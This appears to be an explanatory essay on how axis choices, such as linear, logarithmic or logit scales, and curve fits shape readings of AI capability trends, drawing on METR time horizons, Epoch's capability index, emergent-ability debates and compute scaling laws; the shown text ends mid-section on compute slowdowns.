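# Axis scaling and trend extrapolation in forecasts of AI capability

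## What a capability trend chart shows

A capability trend chart plots a measure of AI models' capability against their release dates or the computing power used to train them. Most include a trend line, a curve fitted to the points, which often extends past the newest model into future years. Forecasters use the extension to estimate when models will reach a given level of capability. They also compare new models with it. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher than expected from an earlier trend.

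Two charts recur in arguments about the pace of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots the time horizon of AI models, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The research group Epoch AI plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks. On linear axes, METR's points rise more and more steeply, while Epoch's rise in nearly a straight line. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes.

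### The parts of the chart

The vertical axis of a capability trend chart shows a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score, which ranges from 0% to 100%, or a time horizon, which has no upper limit. This axis can be linear, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, or logarithmic, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. On a log axis, the step from one minute to ten takes up as much room as the step from ten hours to a hundred. The horizontal axis usually shows release dates. When it shows training compute, it is nearly always logarithmic, because compute varies by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical axis is a log-x chart.

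Whoever draws the chart must also choose which models to include. METR and Epoch AI usually include only those that beat every earlier model on release. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July 2026 but was left out of the frontier series because Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.48 six weeks earlier. A series of records can never fall, so a disappointing release produces a longer gap before the next point rather than a dip. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested its results on three other selections: the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, so that a cluster of releases does not look like faster progress. The report's main conclusions held for the frontier series and all three alternatives.

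The fitted curve is a formula with a few adjustable constants, chosen to bring the curve as close as possible to the points. The extension is the same formula evaluated at later dates.

### Curves and the axes that straighten them

Five formulas cover most of the curves in this literature. In the table, y is the measure, t is time and x is any positive quantity, such as compute. The other letters are constants.

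| Curve | Formula | What stays constant | Axes that make it straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | y = a + bt | The amount added each year | Both linear |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(kt) | The doubling time, ln 2 / k | Log vertical, linear horizontal |
| Power law | y = A·x^p | The multiple, 2^p, that each doubling of x brings | Both logarithmic |
| Hyperbolic | y = A/(T − t) | Each doubling uses up half the time left before T | 1/y vertical, linear horizontal |
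| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | The yearly multiple of y/(L − y) | Logit of y/L vertical, linear horizontal |

A power law in time can rise steeply, but it eventually grows more slowly than any increasing exponential. If a measure grows as the cube of the years since some starting date, it rises eightfold between year 1 and year 2 but only by a third between year 10 and year 11. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, its curve flattens.

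Superexponential growth describes any curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that it bends upward even on a log axis. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, because it reaches infinity at a finite date. If y = 5/(5 − t), with t in years, the measure goes from 1 to 2 in two and a half years, from 2 to 4 in fifteen months and from 4 to 8 in seven and a half months, and at year 5 it has no finite value. A milder case is the double exponential, in which the logarithm of the measure grows exponentially. Epoch AI includes a double exponential among its candidate curves for METR's data but calls it "exponential", because it fits the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon.

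The logistic curve is the usual example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially and then slows towards a ceiling, L. It is steepest at its inflection point, t = m, where it reaches half the ceiling. Well before that point it is very hard to tell from an exponential: at a twentieth of the ceiling it still grows at 95% of its original percentage rate. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line, where p is the share of the ceiling reached so far; it is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a test score the ceiling is known to be 100%, or a little less if some of the questions are faulty. Nobody knows a ceiling for time horizons, so when *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's points as a rival to the exponential, it has to estimate L from the data along with the other parameters.

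### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

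p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, not the date. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how fast success falls off as tasks lengthen. Any other horizon can be calculated from h and β. The 80% horizon, for instance, is h·(1/4)^(1/β), as METR explained in March 2026. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

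Calendar time enters only at the next step, in which Kwa and colleagues plotted the log of the horizon, ln h, against release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. A straight line in ln h means exponential growth in h, and the slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The two ends of the series provide a rough check. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, which works out to one every 193 days. The fitted doubling time is somewhat longer, at least in part because o3 lies above the line.

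A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works independently. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

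### How Epoch builds the ECI

Epoch has no human times to anchor its scale, so it estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that does the same for people and exam questions, except that Epoch works from a model's average score on a whole benchmark rather than its answers to single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation

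score = σ(α(C − D)),

in which C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Their data held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings had a result. That is enough because benchmarks overlap. If one model has taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, its two scores help to show how far apart the tests are, and then models that share no test at all can go on the same scale. A least-squares fit finds the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. The public index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and a Bayesian model has replaced the original fitting method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says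 gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public index. In the 2025 paper, the same models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 is thus 15% higher on one version of the scale and 46% higher on the other, and neither percentage is meaningful. The index is useful instead for comparing gaps between scores. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

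### Acceleration is relative to a scale

A monotone transformation is a rescaling that keeps the order of the values but may change the gaps between them. Logarithms, logits and odds are examples. A model that beats another on the old scale still does on the new one, but the latest gain may be larger than the previous gain on one scale and smaller on the other.

Suppose that five models, released a year apart, score 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% on the same test.

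| Year | Score | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logits | Odds of success | Multiple of last year's odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | – | −2.0 | – | 0.14 | – |
| 2 | 27% | 15 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 23 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 73% | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.70 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 15 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.33 | 2.7 |

Progress in percentage points speeds up, holds steady and then slows, so a commentator in year 5 could report that the gains had shrunk by a third. Progress is linear in logits and exponential in odds, with each model's odds about 2.7 times those of the last. The successive models cut the failure rate by 17, 32, 46 and 56%, which looks like acceleration even in proportional terms. Every column comes from the same five scores, and those scores don't determine which column shows the true pace. With a single benchmark of average discrimination,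 the ECI equation would return the logit column, up to the choice of zero and unit.

Calculus gives the general rule. Let z = g(y) be the rescaled measure, with g increasing, and let primes on y and z stand for rates of change over time. Then z′ = g′(y)·y′, which has the same sign as y′, so a rise stays a rise. The curvature is

z″ = g′(y)·y″ + g″(y)·(y′)².

The g″ term comes only from the bend in the new scale, and it can cancel or outweigh the curvature of the original record. Any smooth, steadily rising curve becomes a perfectly straight line when g is the inverse of that curve. A straight line is therefore informative only if there was a reason to choose the axis before looking at the line, and which axis best represents AI capability is still disputed.

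METR's and Epoch's charts differ in this way. Using models with both kinds of measurement, Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes was roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85). For o3, whose capability they put at 2.51, it gives 108 minutes, compared with METR's 110. Equal increases in capability thus multiply the time horizon by equal factors. When the ECI was launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to about one doubling. A frontier that rises in a straight line on Epoch's chart therefore rises exponentially on METR's, where it looks straight only on a log axis.

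A claim of acceleration should therefore specify the scale used. When Epoch tested for acceleration in April 2026, it used the untransformed ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a horizon that doubled at a steady rate counted as a constant pace. Measured in minutes, the same trend counts as acceleration, because doubling from one hour adds one hour and doubling from eight hours adds eight.

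## Choosing the vertical axis

A chart shows how fast capability is growing only if equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal differences in capability. A measure with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. Nobody has found an interval scale for AI capability. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob (2026) compares benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror because they stretch some parts of the capability range and squeeze others, depending on which tasks the designers included. Common measures distort capability in different ways, some of them predictable.

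### Percent correct

Percent correct is easy to understand and requires no statistical model. Vaintrob considers such scores good enough for ranking models loosely and for recording milestones, but not for judging the size of an advance. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, had about 300 problems when Vaintrob wrote, so a jump of 20 points meant solving about 60 more. That jump could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from a single new skill that made 60 similar problems solvable. The scores can also leave the ranking in doubt. In early 2026, one of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to solve about 60% of the easier problems and 5% of the hardest tier, while another solved about 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest tier.

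Scores also have a ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models had improved from about 12% to about 94% by March 2026, when the management professor Ethan Mollick drew an exponential curve through the results. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick, notes that the curve had already reached 100% at the end of 2025, where Mollick had to flatten it, and that the eight newest models all fell below it. Mollick drew a similar curve for GDPval, which records how often graders prefer an AI's work to a human expert's. That curve was at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% after another 48 days.

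The reply is right that an exponential can't describe these scores for long, but its conclusion that they are evidence of slowing progress in AI doesn't follow. If a model's score is p, a small gain in logits raises it by p(1 − p) times that gain. One logit therefore adds about 25 points near a score of 50%, but fewer than 6 near 94%. A series of models that improved by one logit a year, starting from 94%, would gain 3.7 points in the first year and 1.4 in the second. Because scores near the top flatten even when models improve steadily, flattening there is little evidence of a slowdown. Flattening near 50% would be better evidence that progress had slowed.

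### Strict scoring and "emergent" abilities

The scoring rule can also distort scores at the bottom of the range. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

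Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced much of the sudden improvement on some tasks to the metric. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 60% to 70, 80, 90 and 100% raises the score from 0.6% to 3, 11, 35 and 100%. Steady improvement per token therefore appears on the chart as a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

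"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic problems and models of the GPT-3 family. When the paper replaces exact accuracy with edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer right, the same outputs improve smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade. The paper also makes image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all or nothing.

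Later work suggests that the choice of metric only partly explains why gains in capability can be abrupt or hard to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots performance against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) finds that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how much probability a model gives to a few particular wrong options, which is hard to predict. Edit distance, the smoother metric, may be better for extrapolating a trend, but exact accuracy may be better for judging whether a model is useful, because a multiplication answer with one wrong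 digit doesn't help the person who asked for it.

### Logits and index scores

Plotting logits removes the ceiling but adds noise near 0% and 100%. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer moves a model at 50% by 0.02 logits and a model at 99% by 0.7. A perfect score has no finite logit. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 98% and cannot rise above 3.9 logits.

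The ECI reduces these problems by combining benchmarks, so that harder tests can measure progress once models max out the easier ones. But which steps count as equal on its scale depends on the logistic curve that links capability to score. As Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which each percentage point of score between 0 and 100% represents the same amount of capability. The two fitted about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. On a single benchmark, the logistic curve makes the step from 27 to 50% equal to the step from 73 to 88%, while the clipped line makes the first step about 1.5 times as large as the second.

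Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because changing the link would not alter the chart's broad shape. But replacing every ECI score with the model's rank would also preserve that shape, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. The stable shape is therefore little reassurance, because ranks are a very poor measure of pace. A company could create an apparent burst of progress by rank if it split one large advance into a hundred small releases.

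The larger worry is that benchmark designers aim their tests at the models of the day. If new tests separate models more finely than old ones, a given improvement produces a bigger rise in score. The ECI can distinguish this effect from faster progress only on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Gaps between ECI scores also don't always match people's impressions. On the 2025 scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, though many people found the later advance less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on the older models might be the cause. Lewis's explanation is that the gaps are largely products of the modelling assumptions and won't necessarily match anyone's idea of capability.

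### Task length and raw score

Task length seems more like a real scale, because minutes have a true zero and "twice as long" has a plain meaning. Vaintrob counts time horizons among the measures with natural units. Cotra, who works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Lewis replies that the time horizon is nearly the raw score in another form. METR's formula for success has the same structure as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. METR also gives every model essentially the same tasks, so the share of tasks a model passes almost determines its estimated ability. The log of the horizon should therefore rise in nearly a straight line with the raw score. Lewis finds that it does, and that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 points of raw score.

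Three models from 2025 provide a rough check. The table uses the time horizons METR reported soon after each release. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The 110 minutes for o3 in the previous section is METR's later revision.

| Model | Raw score | 50% horizon | Doublings since o3 | Doublings at 6 points each |
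| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 66% | 92 minutes | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 137 minutes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes | 1.7 | 1.5 |

A reader who saw only the second column would conclude that AI had gained nine points, while a reader who saw only the third would conclude that its horizon had tripled.

The 6 points per doubling are roughly what the spread of task lengths would produce. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a log axis, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of them (1/16.7) within reach. Where tasks are scarcer, a doubling requires fewer points. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, or about 4% of the total for each doubling. That fits the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, where a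 gain of five points corresponded to slightly more than one doubling.

METR's exponential depends both on the spread of tasks METR chose and on its finding that scores rose fairly steadily across that spread. Lewis suspects that a flaw shared by METR's scale and the ECI, rather than faster progress, may explain why both bend upward in 2024.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis argues that treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to absurd results. On METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this measure a minor version update advanced AI further than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

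The two figures are not very reliable. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, the lower end of which is only 25 minutes above the estimate for Opus 4.5. The result also depends on a handful of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. Most other models' horizons change by no more than about 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks. If that is also true of Opus 4.5, the gain shrinks to between 109 and 167 minutes, or roughly a third to two thirds of all earlier gains combined. Lewis also notes that the gain on the 80% horizon is only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined.

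But the argument doesn't depend on Opus 4.6. Lewis observes that if a quantity doubles every six months, it always gains more in the last seven months than in all the time before. The same is true of money earning compound interest, and nobody concludes that pounds are a bad measure of money. The reductio works against anyone who treats an hour of horizon as a fixed amount of capability, but it doesn't show that the horizon is growing at a different rate. On a log axis, the step to Opus 4.6 looks ordinary, at 1.3 doublings compared with 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5.

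### What an hour means

One reply to Lewis is that the time horizon, unlike the raw score, corrects for the mix of tasks. If METR added a hundred tasks of a few seconds each, every recent model's raw score would go up, but the task length at which each model succeeds half the time should hardly change.

The wide range of task lengths also limits how much errors in the human times affect the trend. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, argues in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the lengths cover about four orders of magnitude, so even errors that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the whole line would shift on a log axis but keep its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human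 times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

Lewis accepts that the curve is robust but questions whether its exponential shape tells us about AI. In studies of people taking tests, completion times tend to follow the pattern

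time ∝ e^(difficulty − ability),

so each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time. A task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below, as shopping for groceries consists of driving to the shop, finding the food and driving home, and this alone would make times multiply. If the pattern holds for METR's tasks, a steady gain in ability appears as exponential growth in hours, and taking the logarithm simply recovers the ability. It also means that a task has no length of its own, only a length for a particular group of people. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's own code.

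An hour still has a meaning outside the test, unlike a point on the ECI. People can estimate how long a job would take them and compare that with a model's horizon. The comparison works only where human time predicts difficulty for AI. It does for METR's software tasks, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found only a weak relation for questions about videos. A horizon measured in one field also doesn't apply to others. According to Kwa, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

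Another argument for keeping hours on the axis is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much, whatever has happened to its intelligence. Lewis considers this reasonable, within limits. Kwa, though, warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates, because although a person may have to step in half as often, each failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. The evidence so far links horizons to productivity only loosely. By Lewis's account, horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software developers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a heavily qualified 20% gain. Lewis would rather look at economic figures directly, since revenue is already measured in dollars. But extrapolating a trend can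 be unsafe even when its unit is a natural one. One commenter on Lewis's essay noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. If it does, every doubling of the horizon is an equal step in difficulty, which is the best argument for a log axis. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. All 26 AIs shared one curve, which could take almost any shape as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer.

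The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly coincide. The correction therefore matters most for the middle of METR's chart, where several doublings reflect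 less progress than they seem to.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't involve minutes. When they rescaled these scores to the log axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's points are thus a good record of ability on its tasks, much as Lewis argues, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. This may not last, because tasks of several days or weeks could include new flat or steep stretches, which a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal.

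METR is already short of such tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Any set of tasks limits the horizon it can measure, even though hours have no upper limit. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, just as a perfect score has no finite logit.

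### Which success rate?

A time horizon also requires a choice of success rate, and the choice can change how models rank. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model's 50% horizon can even fall when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the extra successes made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

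*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, argues against any fixed success rate, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. The people who attempted METR's tasks had a 50% horizon of just 98 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5. The post instead looks for the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than those people. This is the length c at which the two fitted curves cross:

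ln c = (a·ln h − b·ln H)/(a − b).

Here h is the AI's 50% horizon and a is its slope (β in METR's formula); H and b are the same quantities for people. For GPT-5, c is about four and a half hours. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The faster growth comes largely from the shrinking denominator, a − b. AIs' success rates used to fall much faster than people's as tasks got longer, but the difference has narrowed, and the crossing point goes to infinity as a − b approaches zero. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people, and the post calculated a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The formula gives about 240 billion minutes with these rounded slopes and Opus 4.5's own horizon of 289 minutes. Lowering the human slope to 0.37 reduces that to 180 million minutes.

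The post warns readers not to take the 444 billion minutes literally, and the human data are a further weakness. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If better-motivated people managed 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. Comparing AIs with people is sensible, but this measure is too unstable to support a doubling time of 1.9 months, because changing one assumption about the people can reduce it from 444 billion minutes to 36.

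## Choosing the horizontal axis

Release dates make a convenient horizontal axis because every model has one and nobody has to estimate it, but they don't show why a model is better than the last. The company may have bought more chips or found a better training method, and a chart against time combines the effects of all such causes. Charts against compute or money separate some of them, and can look very different, because models that improve quickly per year may improve slowly per dollar.

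| Horizontal axis | What the slope measures | What an extension assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | Gain per year from all causes | The causes keep growing as they have |
| Training compute | Gain from a larger training run | Someone can pay for the larger run |
| Inference compute (used to run a trained model) | Gain from letting a model work longer | Longer work keeps helping |
| Cost per task | Gain from spending more on each task | The task is worth the money |

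### Log-x charts

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One chart plotted accuracy against training compute, and the other plotted it against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. The points rose in nearly straight lines, and the caption described performance as improving smoothly.

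Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that plotting scores against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis makes the results look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by a constant factor, so strongly diminishing returns look steady. A log scale on the vertical axis, by contrast, makes exponential growth look merely steady.

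On o1's inference chart, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as compute grew by a factor of 100. Each ten-point gain therefore required about 2.15 times as much compute (2.15⁶ ≈ 100), and the gain from 70% to 80% accounted for more than half of the compute used to reach 80%.

The training chart was less steep. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced o1's reasoning. This estimate depends partly on the vertical axis. Accuracy on the training chart rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute if progress is linear in percentage points, and about 11,000 times if it is linear in logits.

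Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt any such figure. The figure comes from a few points on unlabelled axes, and a better training algorithm can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scales than o1's, a newer algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would reduce a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

Ord also compares o1 with brute force, meaning running a model many times and keeping the best answer. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 20% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts and an 80% chance after 160, so the same 60-point gain takes about seven times the compute. A benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty, which spreads the rise over a wider range of compute, and published charts of repeated sampling also look fairly straight between 20% and 80%. A straight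 line on a log-x chart is therefore not evidence that a model reasons better than brute force would, though Ord guesses that o1 does. The comparison is also slightly unfair to o1, which had to give a single answer, whereas brute force needs a way to recognise the right one using little compute.

Comparing points at different places on the horizontal axis can also mislead. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it scored as high as 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, compared with 32% for o1. OpenAI had tuned this version of o3 for the benchmark, and the 88% came from a setting that used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's cheapest one. That setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Many readers took the higher score as three months of progress, but the two models never ran at the same cost, so the chart couldn't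 show how much of the gain came from o3 being a better model.

Ord would like developers to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute, alongside brute force and people. A steeper curve or a higher plateau would count as substantial progress. Ord gives less credit to a curve that moves left, because this only reduces the compute needed for a given score by a constant factor. That seems too strict for forecasting, because repeated reductions compound. If researchers reduce the compute needed by a factor of three every year, the same score will take 1/243 of the compute after five years.

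### The 2020 scaling laws

The case for building ever larger models rested partly on charts with two logarithmic axes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's test loss, its error in predicting text kept out of its training, falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. For compute, the relationship was

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

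Halving the loss requires multiplying compute by a factor m for which m^(−0.05) = 1/2, so m = 2^20, or about a million. By the same calculation, it takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that the original chart also shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 while compute rises by six orders of magnitude. The line runs from one corner to the other only because the software fitted the axes to the data, so the steepness of a power law drawn this way is meaningless without the numbers on the axes.

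Ord calls this poor but predictable scaling. Whether it is poor depends on how much halving the loss matters. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By the 2020 formula, that increase cuts the loss by only 19%, yet Ord agrees that both models were very perceptible leaps.

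### From compute to calendar time

Diminishing returns to compute are compatible with steady progress over time, provided that compute grows exponentially. Suppose that

score = a + b·log(compute),

and that compute multiplies by g each year, so that after t years it is C₀·g^t. Substituting gives

score = a + b·log C₀ + (b·log g)·t.

If a benchmark score rises by b points for each order of magnitude of compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the score plotted against time is a straight line with a slope of b·log₁₀ g points per year. The score stops rising only if compute stops growing. If b is 10, the score rises about 6 points a year when compute quadruples yearly and about 3 when it doubles, because log 4 is twice log 2.

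Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, has grown about twelvefold a year. The effect of slower hardware growth therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve.

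| Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Points gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 10.8 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 7.8 |
| 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 5.4 |

If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the slope falls by 28%. It falls by half only if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as it might if researchers need compute to test their ideas.

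### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress does slow in step. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to an equation that economists use for research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ)·E^λ.

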